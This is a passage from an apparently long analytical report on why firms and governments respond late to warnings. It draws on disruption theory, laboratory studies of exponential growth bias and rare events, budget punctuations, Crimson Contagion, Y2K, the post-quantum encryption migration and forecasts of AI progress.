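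Christensen had answered earlier criticism of this kind. According to King and Baatartogtokh, he argued that statistical measures are too blunt to detect disruption, and that careful case studies show that the theory explains why leading firms failed in industry after industry. Partly in response, they studied his cases one by one.

Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*, a commentary on an economics blog, offers a more specific defense. It treats the first condition as a rule for deciding where the theory applies, so the test should exclude the 24 cases without steady improvement. It considers the second condition a side issue, because a firm could serve its current customers perfectly and still lose to a newcomer. But its remaining objection would make the theory harder to confirm, because it limits the theory to firms that never recover, while King and Baatartogtokh had told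 experts that "floundered" could mean losing significant market share.

Baatartogtokh replied in the comments that excess improvement is central to the theory because it explains why newcomers find neglected customers to serve. He also pointed out that Christensen and Raynor had picked the cases themselves, which should have made the test easy to pass. Both sides have a point. Without the excess-improvement condition, the theory fits more cases but is vaguer, and managers who use the popular version mostly rely on this vaguer theory.

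The cases relevant to underreaction are those in which incumbents could have responded but floundered. The published counts do not give the number of such cases, but it must be between 18 and 47 of the 77 (23% to 61%). Some of those firms may have been right not to fight. One expert on disk drives told King and Baatartogtokh that "on average, managers make the right choices", because firms with the necessary skills tended to adopt the new technology and weaker firms made what they could from the old one.

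King and Baatartogtokh suggest that incumbents were simply outnumbered in at least 30% of the cases. When highways spread across the United States after the Second World War, hundreds of restaurant chains rushed to open along them. Suppose 10 old chains and 190 new ones each have a 5% chance of finding a format that works. On average, 9.5 new chains and 0.5 old ones will succeed, even though the old chains are as good at adapting as the new ones.

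### Why some replacements take decades

A firm that expects a new technology to win still has to judge how soon. *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, by Adner and Kapoor (2016), argues that the S-shaped performance curves of the old and new technologies are not enough to predict this. A new technology usually depends on other products and services, as electric cars depend on chargers, and it cannot spread until they are ready. Improvements in the parts around the old technology may also extend its life.

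The speed of replacement depends on both, which gives four combinations:

| Is everything the new technology needs ready? | Can the old technology still improve much? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Quick replacement |
| Yes | Yes | The two coexist for a long time, and the new one gains gradually |
| No | No | The old one keeps its market for years, then loses it quickly |
| No | Yes | The slowest replacement |

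The third combination is the most dangerous for an incumbent. The company's sales stay steady while the missing parts are unfinished, and it can mistake this for evidence that customers prefer the old product. Kodak's experience with digital photography was arguably an example.

Adner and Kapoor tested the framework on ten technology changes between 1972 and 2009 in the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon, and it matched the pace of these changes well. The industry is a good test because chipmakers also need suitable light sources, lenses, masks and light-sensitive chemicals before they can use a new machine. However, ten cases in one industry are few, and the researchers classified them afterward, whereas a manager has to judge in advance whether an unfinished part will take two years or fifteen.

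### The cost of moving too soon

If replacement can take decades, an incumbent can also lose money by acting early, and fiber optics illustrates the risk. Kaplan and Eggers measured how fast or how heavily fiber-optic firms moved, but not whether moving was profitable. strategy+business' *Irrational Exuberance* describes how new telephone operators built more networks than demand could support, first in long-distance fiber, then in local service and later in wireless. Equipment makers that had entered the optical market promptly were then selling to customers with too much capacity. The forecast that fiber would carry the world's communications was right, but many companies that acted on it still suffered.

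A firm can also foresee the change correctly and choose the wrong version of the new technology. J.P. Eggers studied failed investments of this kind in *Falling Flat* (2012). In flat-panel televisions, for instance, plasma and liquid crystal screens competed for years before liquid crystal won. Any television maker could see that flat screens would replace glass tubes, but one that started early with plasma ended up with factories and skills for the losing design. A rival that waited could go straight to liquid crystal. The early firm may still have learned useful lessons, such as what buyers wanted from a flat screen.

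Even choosing the right design did not guarantee a profit. An expert on digital displays told King and Baatartogtokh that Sony should have recognized that it lacked advantages in that market and prepared to leave, instead of losing money defending its position.

Specialists' warnings are sometimes wrong. In 1995 Bower and Christensen warned that disk drive makers were neglecting 1.8-inch drives, just as they had neglected earlier small drives. When a marketing executive at Conner Peripherals disagreed in print, they replied that he was making the mistake they had described. He was right, and 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives went on to dominate the industry. In 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would displace X-rays and other radiation imaging. Radiation imaging improved so quickly that ultrasound remained a specialized tool, and a hospital supplier that acted on the forecast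 would have left a growing business for a smaller one.

Most of the statistical studies leave out mistakes of this kind, because researchers usually choose a technology after it has become important. Fiber optics, digital photography, internet telephony and the 3.5-inch disk drive all succeeded, so firms that hesitated over them look slow. Including every firm in an industry does not remove this selection bias, because it comes from the choice of technologies.

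Suppose an incumbent faces ten new technologies that look equally promising. Entering each one early costs 10 and saves the firm 30 if the technology takes over. If three take over, entering all ten costs 100 and saves 90, for a net loss of 10. Researchers who study only the three successes will find that early entry gained 20 each time, and will conclude that firms that waited had underreacted. In this example, entering early is worthwhile only when more than a third of such technologies succeed.

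A fair test would list the technologies that informed people took seriously in a particular year and follow all of them, including the ones that failed. Christensen and Raynor's 77 cases come closer to such a list than the other samples because they include a failed prediction, the one about ultrasound. But Christensen and Raynor chose the cases to illustrate a theory, so the cases cannot show what proportion of serious warnings turn out to be right.

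## Laboratory experiments on warnings and fast growth

Researchers struggle to show in field studies that a slow organization made a mistake, because nobody knows for certain how likely the change was or what acting on it would have earned. In a laboratory, they set the odds and payoffs themselves, so they know the best decision and can measure how far people fall short of it. The drawback is that most participants are students or people paid to take part online, playing for small sums.

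### Underestimating fast growth

Suppose a quantity doubles every seven months, from 1 today to 2 in seven months. A straight line through these two readings gives about 6 after three years, but the true figure is 2 to the power of 36/7, or about 35. The quantity passes 6 after 18 months, so a planner who relies on the line has half the time the plan assumes. Redrawing the line through the two latest readings raises the forecast for the same date to 10 after fourteen months, 17 after twenty-one and 25 after twenty-eight, all still too low.

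Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate such growth *exponential growth bias*. In Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria's classic 1975 experiment, 90% of participants estimated less than half the correct answer and two-thirds estimated less than a tenth of it, according to Teichman and Zamir (2022).

Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), argue that people correctly multiply by a constant factor at each step rather than extending a straight line. But the factor they choose is far too small. When a quantity grows 2.7-fold at each step, the model implies that people use a factor of about 1.2.

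Wagenaar and Timmers also tested whether more data would help, using 128 psychology students in Leiden. The students saw the same growth curves as three, five or seven numbers. One curve rose from 3 to 148 and would reach about 8,100 if extended by the same distance. According to a model fitted to the students' answers, the typical forecast was about 780 from three numbers, 440 from five and 320 from seven. More frequent readings made the forecasts worse, probably because people judge growth from the differences between neighboring readings, which shrink as readings become more frequent. In the seven-month example, a line through two readings taken a month apart reaches only 4.7 after three years.

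*On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) argues that the 1975 experiment was flawed, even though scientists cited it more and more during the COVID-19 pandemic. Newer experiments have found the same bias, so the evidence for it does not depend on the 1975 experiment.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans in March 2020. In the first, participants estimated the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. In another study, all participants learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then forecast the number 15 days ahead. Those who forecast it in five three-day steps gave final figures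 173% higher than those who answered in one go.

The stepwise group was also more supportive of social distancing and a lockdown. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.024), but Lammers and colleagues do not report its size. Supporting a policy in a questionnaire is also much easier than paying for it.

How the forecaster states the growth matters too. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, one group of participants saw daily growth rates and another saw the equivalent doubling times. Both groups then estimated how many cases there would be and how many would be prevented by going from fast to slow growth.

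| Question | How the growth was stated | Share who underestimated | Median answer | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow growth | 9% a day | 65% | 5,000 | 12,923 |
| Slow growth | Doubling every 8 days | 41% | 15,000 | 13,105 |
| Fast growth | 26% a day | 90% | 15,000 | 999,253 |
| Fast growth | Doubling every 3 days | 67% | 256,000 | 997,376 |
| Cases prevented by slowing down | From 26% to 9% a day | 94% | 8,600 | 986,330 |
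| Cases prevented by slowing down | From doubling every 3 days to every 8 | 87% | 82,000 | 984,271 |

Each group had between 102 and 116 people. They were highly educated and aware of the bias, but they still showed it. The last two rows matter most for preparedness, because people undervalued early action even more than they underestimated growth. In a related experiment in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 66% of those who saw growth rates and 76% of those who saw doubling times estimated that the benefit of slowing the disease was smaller than the difference between their own two forecasts.

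An organization can avoid most of this bias with a spreadsheet. Kodak's forecasters, for example, predicted roughly when film would decline 24 years ahead. The bias is more likely to matter when senior people judge a chart by eye. In Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, 521 people extended straight-line trends accurately but misjudged exponential ones. *Is my visualization better than yours* found that a logarithmic scale, on which steady doubling appears as a straight line, helps people predict, but that they often misread the current values on it. Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, found that showing people the past numbers instead of a graph reduced the bias.

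These experiments also tend to assume that growth will continue. Wagenaar and Timmers told their students to suppose that it "goes on uninhibited", but the growth of real technologies often levels off. A manager who forecasts less growth than the trend implies may be expecting this rather than miscalculating.

### Learning from events that rarely happen

People can misjudge a rare event even when nothing is growing. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel choices between two gambles. One choice, which resembled a decision about insurance, was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better on average.

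Half of the students read the odds, and the other half learned them by clicking two buttons as often as they liked, with each click showing one possible result, before making a single choice for real money. Of those who read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by clicking. Across six such problems, the share choosing the better gamble differed between the groups by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight.

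The main reason was that the students took few samples. The median student clicked 15 times per problem, and 78% of students saw the rare result less often than its odds implied. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that small samples are only part of the explanation and that people also give rare results too little weight after seeing them. Either way, experience is a poor guide to rare disasters. An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 74% chance of never happening during a manager's 30-year career.

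Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Parents who read this figure may worry more than doctors who have vaccinated many children without seeing a seizure. An organization may have a similar split between risk analysts, who read the odds, and operating managers, who rely on what they have seen. The experiment suggests that the analysts would worry too much and the managers too little, so whether the organization as a whole underprepares would depend on whose judgment controls spending.

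### Meyer's hurricane games

After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, sales of new US flood insurance policies rose by 53%, then fell back to their earlier level by 2008. People may have forgotten the danger, or they may have bought too much insurance in a panic and then corrected the mistake. To distinguish between these explanations, *Failing to Learn from Experience about Catastrophes* (Meyer, 2012) used a computer game in which the right amount of protection was known.

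Meyer first set out how forgetting could work. Let *P* be the chance that a homeowner buys storm shutters this year. It depends on last year's chance and on *x*, the encouragement that last year's events gave:

*P*(this year) = *α* × *P*(last year) + (1 − *α*) × *x*

After a storm, *x* is 1. After a quiet year it is lower, because the owner can only imagine the damage. In Meyer's example, a storm comes in 20% of years, *x* is 0.2 after a quiet year and *α* is 0.6. The owner then buys shutters in only 36% of years on average, even if they are worth buying every year. From there, a storm raises the chance of buying to 62%, and three quiet years after it lower the chance to 45%, 35% and 29%. Under this rule, the owner learns to buy shutters every year only if imagined losses count as much as real ones.

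In the first game, 203 students and university staff each owned a house worth 50,000 in play money and faced 10 to 14 hurricanes a season for three seasons. Before each storm, they could buy partial protection cheaply or full protection for 2,500. They knew each storm's strength and distance, had no spending limit, and could earn up to $50 for doing well.

Players were good at recognizing storms they could ignore, but when full protection was the best choice, they bought 44% too little on average. The share who chose full protection in such cases rose from 33% in the first season to only 50% in the third. In the first season, protection and damage together cost players 274% more per storm than the best strategy would have, and in the third they still cost 186% more.

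Whether players bought any protection depended mainly on how close the storm came. Past losses had little effect on that decision, but they strongly affected how much protection players bought. Players bought more after suffering damage and less after avoiding it. After each storm, the screen showed the damage the player would have suffered without protection, but this had no detectable effect on what players did next. They cut back in the same way whether the storm had missed them or their protection had worked. A near miss by the strongest kind of storm slightly reduced protection the next time.

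In a second game, 130 new players could buy permanent improvements, such as shutters, and seasonal ones that lapsed each year. The best strategy was to buy everything immediately, but players only gradually raised their houses' protection to over 80% of the maximum. Each year, they were slow to replace the seasonal improvements that had lapsed. Organizations may be similarly slow to renew emergency stocks, training and staff that depend on each annual budget, whereas a building or a law stays in place without a new decision.

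### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), 354 students decided on each of 60 winter nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $5,000, so it was worth salting whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%. A computerized adviser recommended when to salt. Even when it followed this rule exactly, 64% of its recommendations to salt were false alarms.

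The researchers then varied how cautious the adviser was. When it recommended salting at a 10% chance of a freeze, it gave nine more false alarms over the 60 nights, and 68% of its recommendations to salt were false alarms. Students with the 20% adviser followed its advice about 16% more often than students without an adviser would have matched it by chance, but the extra false alarms cut this to about 5%. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that LeClerc and Joslyn considered the effect moderate. Reducing false alarms slightly, to 60%, did not significantly improve compliance or decisions. When the adviser recommended salting only at a 40% chance, it gave too few warnings, and students made worse decisions than the best advice would have allowed.

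Giving the probability of a freeze alongside the advice worked better than reducing false alarms. It cut the average expected cost from about $1,052 a night to $1,002, while perfect decisions would have cost $920. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate* describes another game, in which recommendations without probabilities prompted less protective action than probabilities did, because their false certainty made them more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. Giving both a recommendation and a probability captured most of the benefit of each. Explaining how the risk figures led to the recommendation was not a good substitute for giving the figures.

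The salting experiment tested only false-alarm rates from 53% to 68%, so it shows little about warnings that are false nine times out of ten. For real hazards, UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says that a high false-alarm ratio makes warnings less effective at prompting early action over time. Yet when precautions cost much less than disasters, good warnings will often be false alarms. An organization that judges its risk staff by how often their warnings come true will encourage them to warn too late.

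### From individuals to organizations

In all of these experiments, individuals made the decisions. Organizations have specialists, records and meetings, which should help with some of these errors. Expertise alone may not be enough, since Lammers and colleagues cite research that found exponential growth bias among people with more mathematical skill or experience of growth processes, and when correct answers earned money. But a forecasting department can calculate growth in a spreadsheet instead of relying on intuition, and it can consult records of disasters that no current employee remembers.

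A committee could still repeat the mistakes in the hurricane games. People in those games, and in an earlier experiment that Meyer describes, reacted to the latest result even though they knew the odds. Meyer did not test groups and thinks they could do better or worse. Members can learn from each other, but a shared habit of spending too little may be harder to change than an individual one. *Dynamic Simulation as an Approach to Understanding Hurricane Risk Response* (Meyer, Broad and colleagues, 2013) describes Stormview, a simulation that lets participants hear neighbors' opinions and follow the media as a storm approaches. This adds social influence, but each person still decides alone, with no budget to defend to colleagues.

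Real organizations also get much less feedback than the players did. Players in Meyer's first game faced at least 30 storms and saw after each one what protection was worth. A hospital or ministry may face one serious shock in a generation, and the people who decided how much to spend preparing for it may have left by then. Organizations may therefore learn more slowly than the players did, although the experiments cannot show how much more slowly.

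## How governments handled earlier warnings

Ministries have no profits to lose to a new technology and seldom have rivals, so if they also respond late to warnings, protecting old profits cannot be the only cause of delay. Budgets are a good place to check whether they respond late, because governments record them every year and acting on a warning usually costs money.

### Budgets that barely move and then jump

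For decades the standard account of public budgets was *incrementalism*, the idea that officials start from last year's figure and give every program a small, roughly equal increase. The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner found that this describes most programs in most years but misses occasional sharp changes, which they call *punctuations*. In Denmark, the median program's budget changed by 1.4% between 1985 and 1986, but energy and environment lost more than 20%, and foreign affairs and justice gained 13%.

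To study how governments respond to new information, researchers plot how often yearly percentage changes of each size occur across all budget categories over many years. If officials weighed many separate pieces of news about a program and adjusted its budget in proportion, the small influences would add up to roughly a bell curve. Compared with that curve, the actual plots have a much taller peak near zero, fewer moderate changes and more very large ones. Researchers have found this shape in many countries.

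Jones and Baumgartner attribute this pattern to friction in political institutions. Suppose the need for flood defenses grows 3% a year. One government raises the budget 3% every year. In another, a change requires agreement between a ministry, the finance department and the legislature, and nobody takes up the issue until the program is 15% short. This government leaves the budget alone for four years and then raises it by 16%. Both end up with the same annual budget, but on a plot of yearly budget changes, the second government has four at the peak, one in the tail and none in between. Over the four years without an increase, its program also falls short by a total of about 31% of the original annual budget.

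In this example, the jump only catches up with the need. An overcorrection would go further, as when a flood frightens legislators into a 40% increase that their successors later cut. The tails of the plot include both kinds of jump, so they are better evidence of delay than of overreaction.

This peaked, fat-tailed shape could also arise without any delay. Suppose changes in each program follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 3% for the 90% of programs that are stable and 20% for the rest. Kurtosis, the usual measure of this shape, is 3 for a single bell curve but about 21 for this mixture, even though every program responds at once. Workman and Thomas (2024) also describe a recent debate over the traditional statistic, L-kurtosis, which is less sensitive to extreme values than kurtosis.

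Comparisons between institutions are more convincing. Political scientists compared 15 sets of US data, including budgets, election results and stock market returns. All of them had a peaked, fat-tailed distribution of changes, with many very small changes and a few very large ones. The pattern was generally more extreme where a decision needed more people's agreement. A trader can act on news in seconds, but an appropriation takes months and many votes. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) found that differences between countries' budget patterns also matched differences in their formal institutions.

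That article's "law" concerns the mathematical form of the curve. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), two of whom co-wrote the article, qualify such claims, warning that plots on logarithmic scales can mislead researchers into seeing a *power law*, in which the frequency of a change falls as a fixed power of its size. The finding that budgets mostly stand still and occasionally jump does not depend on that form.

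### Voters who reward relief

Friction explains slowness in general, but it does not explain why a government would pay for repairs after a disaster rather than protection before it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examines whether elections are the reason, combining county records of natural disasters and federal spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004.

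Healy and Malhotra found that doubling disaster relief payments before an election raised the vote share of the president's party by about half a percentage point on average, while spending on preparedness brought no detectable reward from voters. They also estimated that $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in later damage.

If each dollar of preparedness prevents $15 of damage, a president who spends $100 million on it would prevent $1.5 billion, mostly after the next election. That spending would win no votes, and it would reduce the later need for relief, which does win votes.

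The $15 figure is an average for past projects, so the next dollar may not save as much. Other estimates for US federal programs are as low as $1.15, which would hardly justify the spending if the damage was years away. The voting result may also partly reflect ignorance, since a family knows when it has received a relief check but may never hear about a strengthened culvert. However, experience of disasters does not seem to increase support for preparedness spending. In a later survey, people in areas prone to fires or hurricanes were no more willing than others to support it.

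### A pandemic exercise in 2019

From January to August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion. The schedule began with a discussion among HHS staff and ended with a four-day rehearsal in August for officials at every level of government, companies and charities (City of Chicago, 2019). The scenario involved a strain of H7N9 influenza that could spread between people. According to HuffPost, tourists carried the imagined virus out of China, and 47 days after the first outbreak officials declared a pandemic that they expected to make 110 million Americans ill.

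HHS's 2019 Crimson Contagion exercise showed that officials were unsure which federal department was in charge, that HHS had no adequate source of money for a severe pandemic, and that the country could not quickly obtain enough protective equipment. HHS completed the *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) in October 2019. The final version, *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), is dated January 2020, the month in which doctors confirmed the first US case of COVID-19.

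The same problems appeared within weeks. Hospitals ran short of masks, states bid against each other for supplies, and in March the White House moved leadership of the response from HHS to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). HuffPost, citing a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the administration had done little about many of the exercise's lessons.

The exercise ended only five months before the virus arrived, too late for anyone to build a domestic mask industry. But officials had time to decide who was in charge, and the criticism that they underreacted is strongest on that point.

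The supply shortage had older causes. The national stockpile sent out about 85 million respirator masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and successive governments did not replace most of them. In 2014, when Ebola reached the United States, Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency funds, according to Pulse. Some of this money went to the HHS office that later ran Crimson Contagion. This fits the pattern Jones and Baumgartner describe, in which governments spend heavily after a scare and little in the quiet years before it.

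Unlike Nokia's senior managers, HHS had accurate written information about its own weaknesses, so ignorance cannot explain its slow response. The scenario involved the wrong virus, which matters for vaccines and antiviral drugs, but masks and a clear chain of command would have helped against either disease.

### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved scarce computer memory by storing years as two digits. In 2000, such a program would calculate that someone born in 1965 was 00 − 65 = −65 years old. Errors of this kind could cause a program to refuse a pension or reject a valid credit card. The fault was simple, but it was in millions of programs, many of them undocumented and written by people who had retired.

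Programmers had raised the year 2000 problem by the 1970s. Few organizations acted then, which was sensible for most because they expected to replace their software long before 2000, but often they didn't replace it. The US Social Security Administration started work in 1989, and most other agencies began in the mid-1990s. This left several years to fix the software, but skilled programmers became more expensive as 2000 approached.

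In February 1998 President Bill Clinton created a council to coordinate repairs for the Year 2000 computer problem and put John Koskinen, a former senior budget official, in charge. The White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies to finish repairing and testing their critical systems by March 31, 1999, which left nine months to fix anything they had missed. It published their progress every quarter, and a congressional subcommittee gave each agency a letter grade. By the deadline, over 90% of about 6,000 critical systems were ready. Congress also limited companies' liability for sharing information about their readiness, so that fear of lawsuits would not stop them from warning each other.

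Federal agencies spent about $8.5 billion in all. The Commerce Department estimated the total national cost at roughly $100 billion, or around 1% of one year's national income, spread over several years.

Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. A US ground station lost the ability to process spy satellite data for a few days, and a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

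People still disagree about whether the Y2K repairs were worth their cost. Critics such as the Australian economist John Quiggin note that Italy, South Korea and Russia did much less and had few serious failures, as did many small businesses and schools that had prepared little. They argue that if the danger had been great enough to justify the spending, these places would have had more trouble. Defenders reply that those countries relied less on old custom-built software, and that latecomers benefited from others' work, since a supplier that repaired a product for American customers usually repaired it for everyone.

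Both sides can be right. Suppose a government has 100 critical systems and 900 minor ones. Each costs 1 to check and repair, and 30% contain a fault that would cause a failure. A failure costs 50 in a critical system but only 0.5 in a minor one, where staff can fix it in an afternoon. Repairing every system costs 1,000 and prevents losses of 1,635, a gain of 635. Repairing only the critical ones costs 100 and prevents losses of 1,500, a gain of 1,400. With these invented figures, repairing everything is far better than doing nothing, even though most of the money is wasted.

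The international comparison mainly shows that organizations spent too much on minor systems. It is weaker evidence about banks, pension agencies and telephone networks, because nearly all of them, in every rich country, made the repairs. When preparation works, the public also gets the impression that there was never a threat, which may be one reason voters do not reward it.

### Encryption that resists quantum computers

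Much of the encryption that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer, which uses the physics of very small particles to calculate, could solve the most important of these problems. No such machine exists yet. *Quantum Computing* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites experts who expect one within 10 to 20 years.

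Even if a code-breaking machine is years away, an adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them later. Suppose an agency's secrets must last ten years and the machine arrives at the end of 2036. Anything sent under the old encryption after the end of 2026 will become readable before the ten years are up. If the agency switches at the end of 2030, it will have exposed four years of messages. Its lead time must therefore cover both the years the switch takes and the years the secrets must last. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, are less urgent because nobody can forge one until the machine exists.

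The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) spent about ten years choosing *post-quantum* algorithms, which cryptographers believe a quantum computer cannot break, and published the first standards in 2024. At that time, the US government aimed to finish switching to them by 2035. President Trump's executive order of June 22, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) set earlier dates for the most important civilian systems, which must use the new algorithms to establish secret keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. Two days later, OMB director Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, gave agencies 120 days to submit a plan and kept 2035 as the date for their remaining systems.

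Military and intelligence systems have separate rules. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new equipment for them must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organizations to finish their highest-priority work by January 1, 2031, according to *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (KBY Technologies, 2026).

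GAO checked 24 agencies against three preparatory practices drawn from OMB's guidance, and none had fully carried out all three. Agencies lacked staff who understood cryptography, procedures for listing the systems that used vulnerable algorithms and for estimating the cost of replacing them, and plans for testing the new algorithms. GAO made 89 recommendations to 23 agencies.

GAO gave the government a confidential version of its audit in September 2025, and preparing a public one took until October 2026, so the findings describe agencies before the new deadlines. More recent evidence is limited. An adviser at the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, described progress as uneven in GovCIO Media's *Agencies Go Beyond Planning as Post-Quantum Deadlines Near*. OMB had told GSA to set up a working group on secure identification within 60 days,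 and GSA (2026) reports that the group met within that time, on August 12, with 17 agencies present.

Vought assumed in his memo that agencies had already used their inventories to identify the old systems that would be hardest to convert, although GAO had found that many had no process for making an inventory. He also told agencies to align their plans with a NIST report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). NIST approved the final version on October 21, one day before the plans were due, so agencies had to work from a draft.

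Companies moved at very different speeds. By late 2025, more than half of the human web traffic through the network company Cloudflare used quantum-resistant key exchange, largely because a few browser makers had turned it on through automatic updates. Replacing the algorithms inside old payment terminals, factory controllers or satellites is far harder. Google's target for migrating its own systems is 2029.

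In late November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a new theoretical attack on *lattices*, the mathematical structures behind two of NIST's new standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, explains that the attack needs a quantum computer and currently takes vastly more computation than older methods. It advises organizations to continue moving to the new standards, but to use the strongest settings they can and to design systems so that they can replace an algorithm quickly. NIST (2026) stood by its standards.

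Two days after the cryptographers' assessment, US security agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption already in use, but none that posed an immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency told operators of sensitive systems to move faster. Anthropic (2026) said on December 5 that its researchers and OpenAI's had each found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. It said these were unrelated to the lattice results and did not affect the new standards. Both companies had planned to convert their own systems several years later, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

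The organizations that had started early because they feared quantum computers were thus also better prepared for a threat that few of them had planned for. But the two AI companies are young and have many engineers, so their new date is a poor guide to how fast a tax office could convert.

### What the year 2000 repair had that the others lacked

| | Year 2000 problem | Pandemic | Quantum-resistant encryption |
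|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the threat | Certain | Unknown | Unknown, though governments have set their own deadlines |
| Who was in charge | Koskinen's council, with each agency answerable to OMB | Unclear between HHS and FEMA | Since June 2026, OMB's director and the National Cyber Director, with a named lead in every agency |
| Could anyone test for the fault? | Yes, by setting a computer's clock forward | Partly, since an exercise tests decisions but not supplies | Partly, since staff can find old algorithms but cannot test the new ones against a future machine |
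| Result | Repairs finished, few failures | Known weaknesses still there when the virus arrived | Preparation incomplete in the latest audit |

A fixed date removes the main argument for delay, which is that an organization might learn it need not prepare. Nothing that happened in 1998 could have canceled January 1, 2000. Managers could also count backward from the date, and everyone could see who was behind. Official deadlines create less pressure because a government can change them. The 2026 order moved the encryption deadlines closer, but a later president could move them back.

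Without a named owner, each department can assume another is responsible. The Crimson Contagion exercise had exposed this confusion. GAO blamed the slow start on quantum threats partly on the lack of a single federal body in charge, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO wants ONCD to be the central office for the nation's strategy*. Koskinen had a small staff and could not order private companies to do anything, but journalists and legislators knew whom to ask.

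Testing was probably the most useful of the three. A programmer could set a test system's clock to December 31, 1999, let it run past midnight, and show a skeptical manager that the payroll program failed. After the repair, the programmer could run the same test to show that it worked. In the spring of 1999, Wall Street firms jointly rehearsed the change by processing imaginary trades dated on either side of the new year. Nobody can run a comparable test for a pandemic, so a health official asking for money has to rely on a forecast, as Kodak's forecasters did.

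The year 2000 work had other advantages. It needed no new science, the US government had a budget surplus by 1998, and company directors faced lawsuits over failures they could plainly have foreseen. Three cases cannot show how much each advantage contributed, particularly when the year 2000 work had all of them and the pandemic had almost none. The encryption case may eventually help to separate their effects. Federal agencies got firm deadlines and named leads in June 2026, but the fault did not become any easier to test, so repeating GAO's audit in a year or two would show how much deadlines and named leads can do on their own.

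## Whether the rise of advanced AI was forecastable

An organization underreacts to advanced AI only if it had a warning it could reasonably have believed. Forecasters have recorded dated predictions about AI for years, often as percentages, so researchers can check them without relying on people's memories of what they expected.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and the technical developments behind them. Some were specialists in fields such as AI or nuclear weapons, and others were *superforecasters*, generalists with an excellent record on earlier questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that were answered first.

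Three of these questions were about how well AI would score on benchmark tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. A fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a 9.7% chance, and specialists a 24.6% chance. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and specialists 8.6%.

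The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Their forecast of how much carbon dioxide would be removed from the air by machines was at least thirty times too high.

In 2022, informed people could see the direction of AI progress but mostly expected it to take longer than it did. A one-in-four chance of a serious shock can justify cheap preparations. But the forecasts were about test scores, and few people outside the field could have said what a high score meant for a hospital or a tax office.

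### Forecasts from 2024 and 2025

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI specialists had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who expected what the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have forecast progress well.

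Several of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel) | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
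| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above the panel's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
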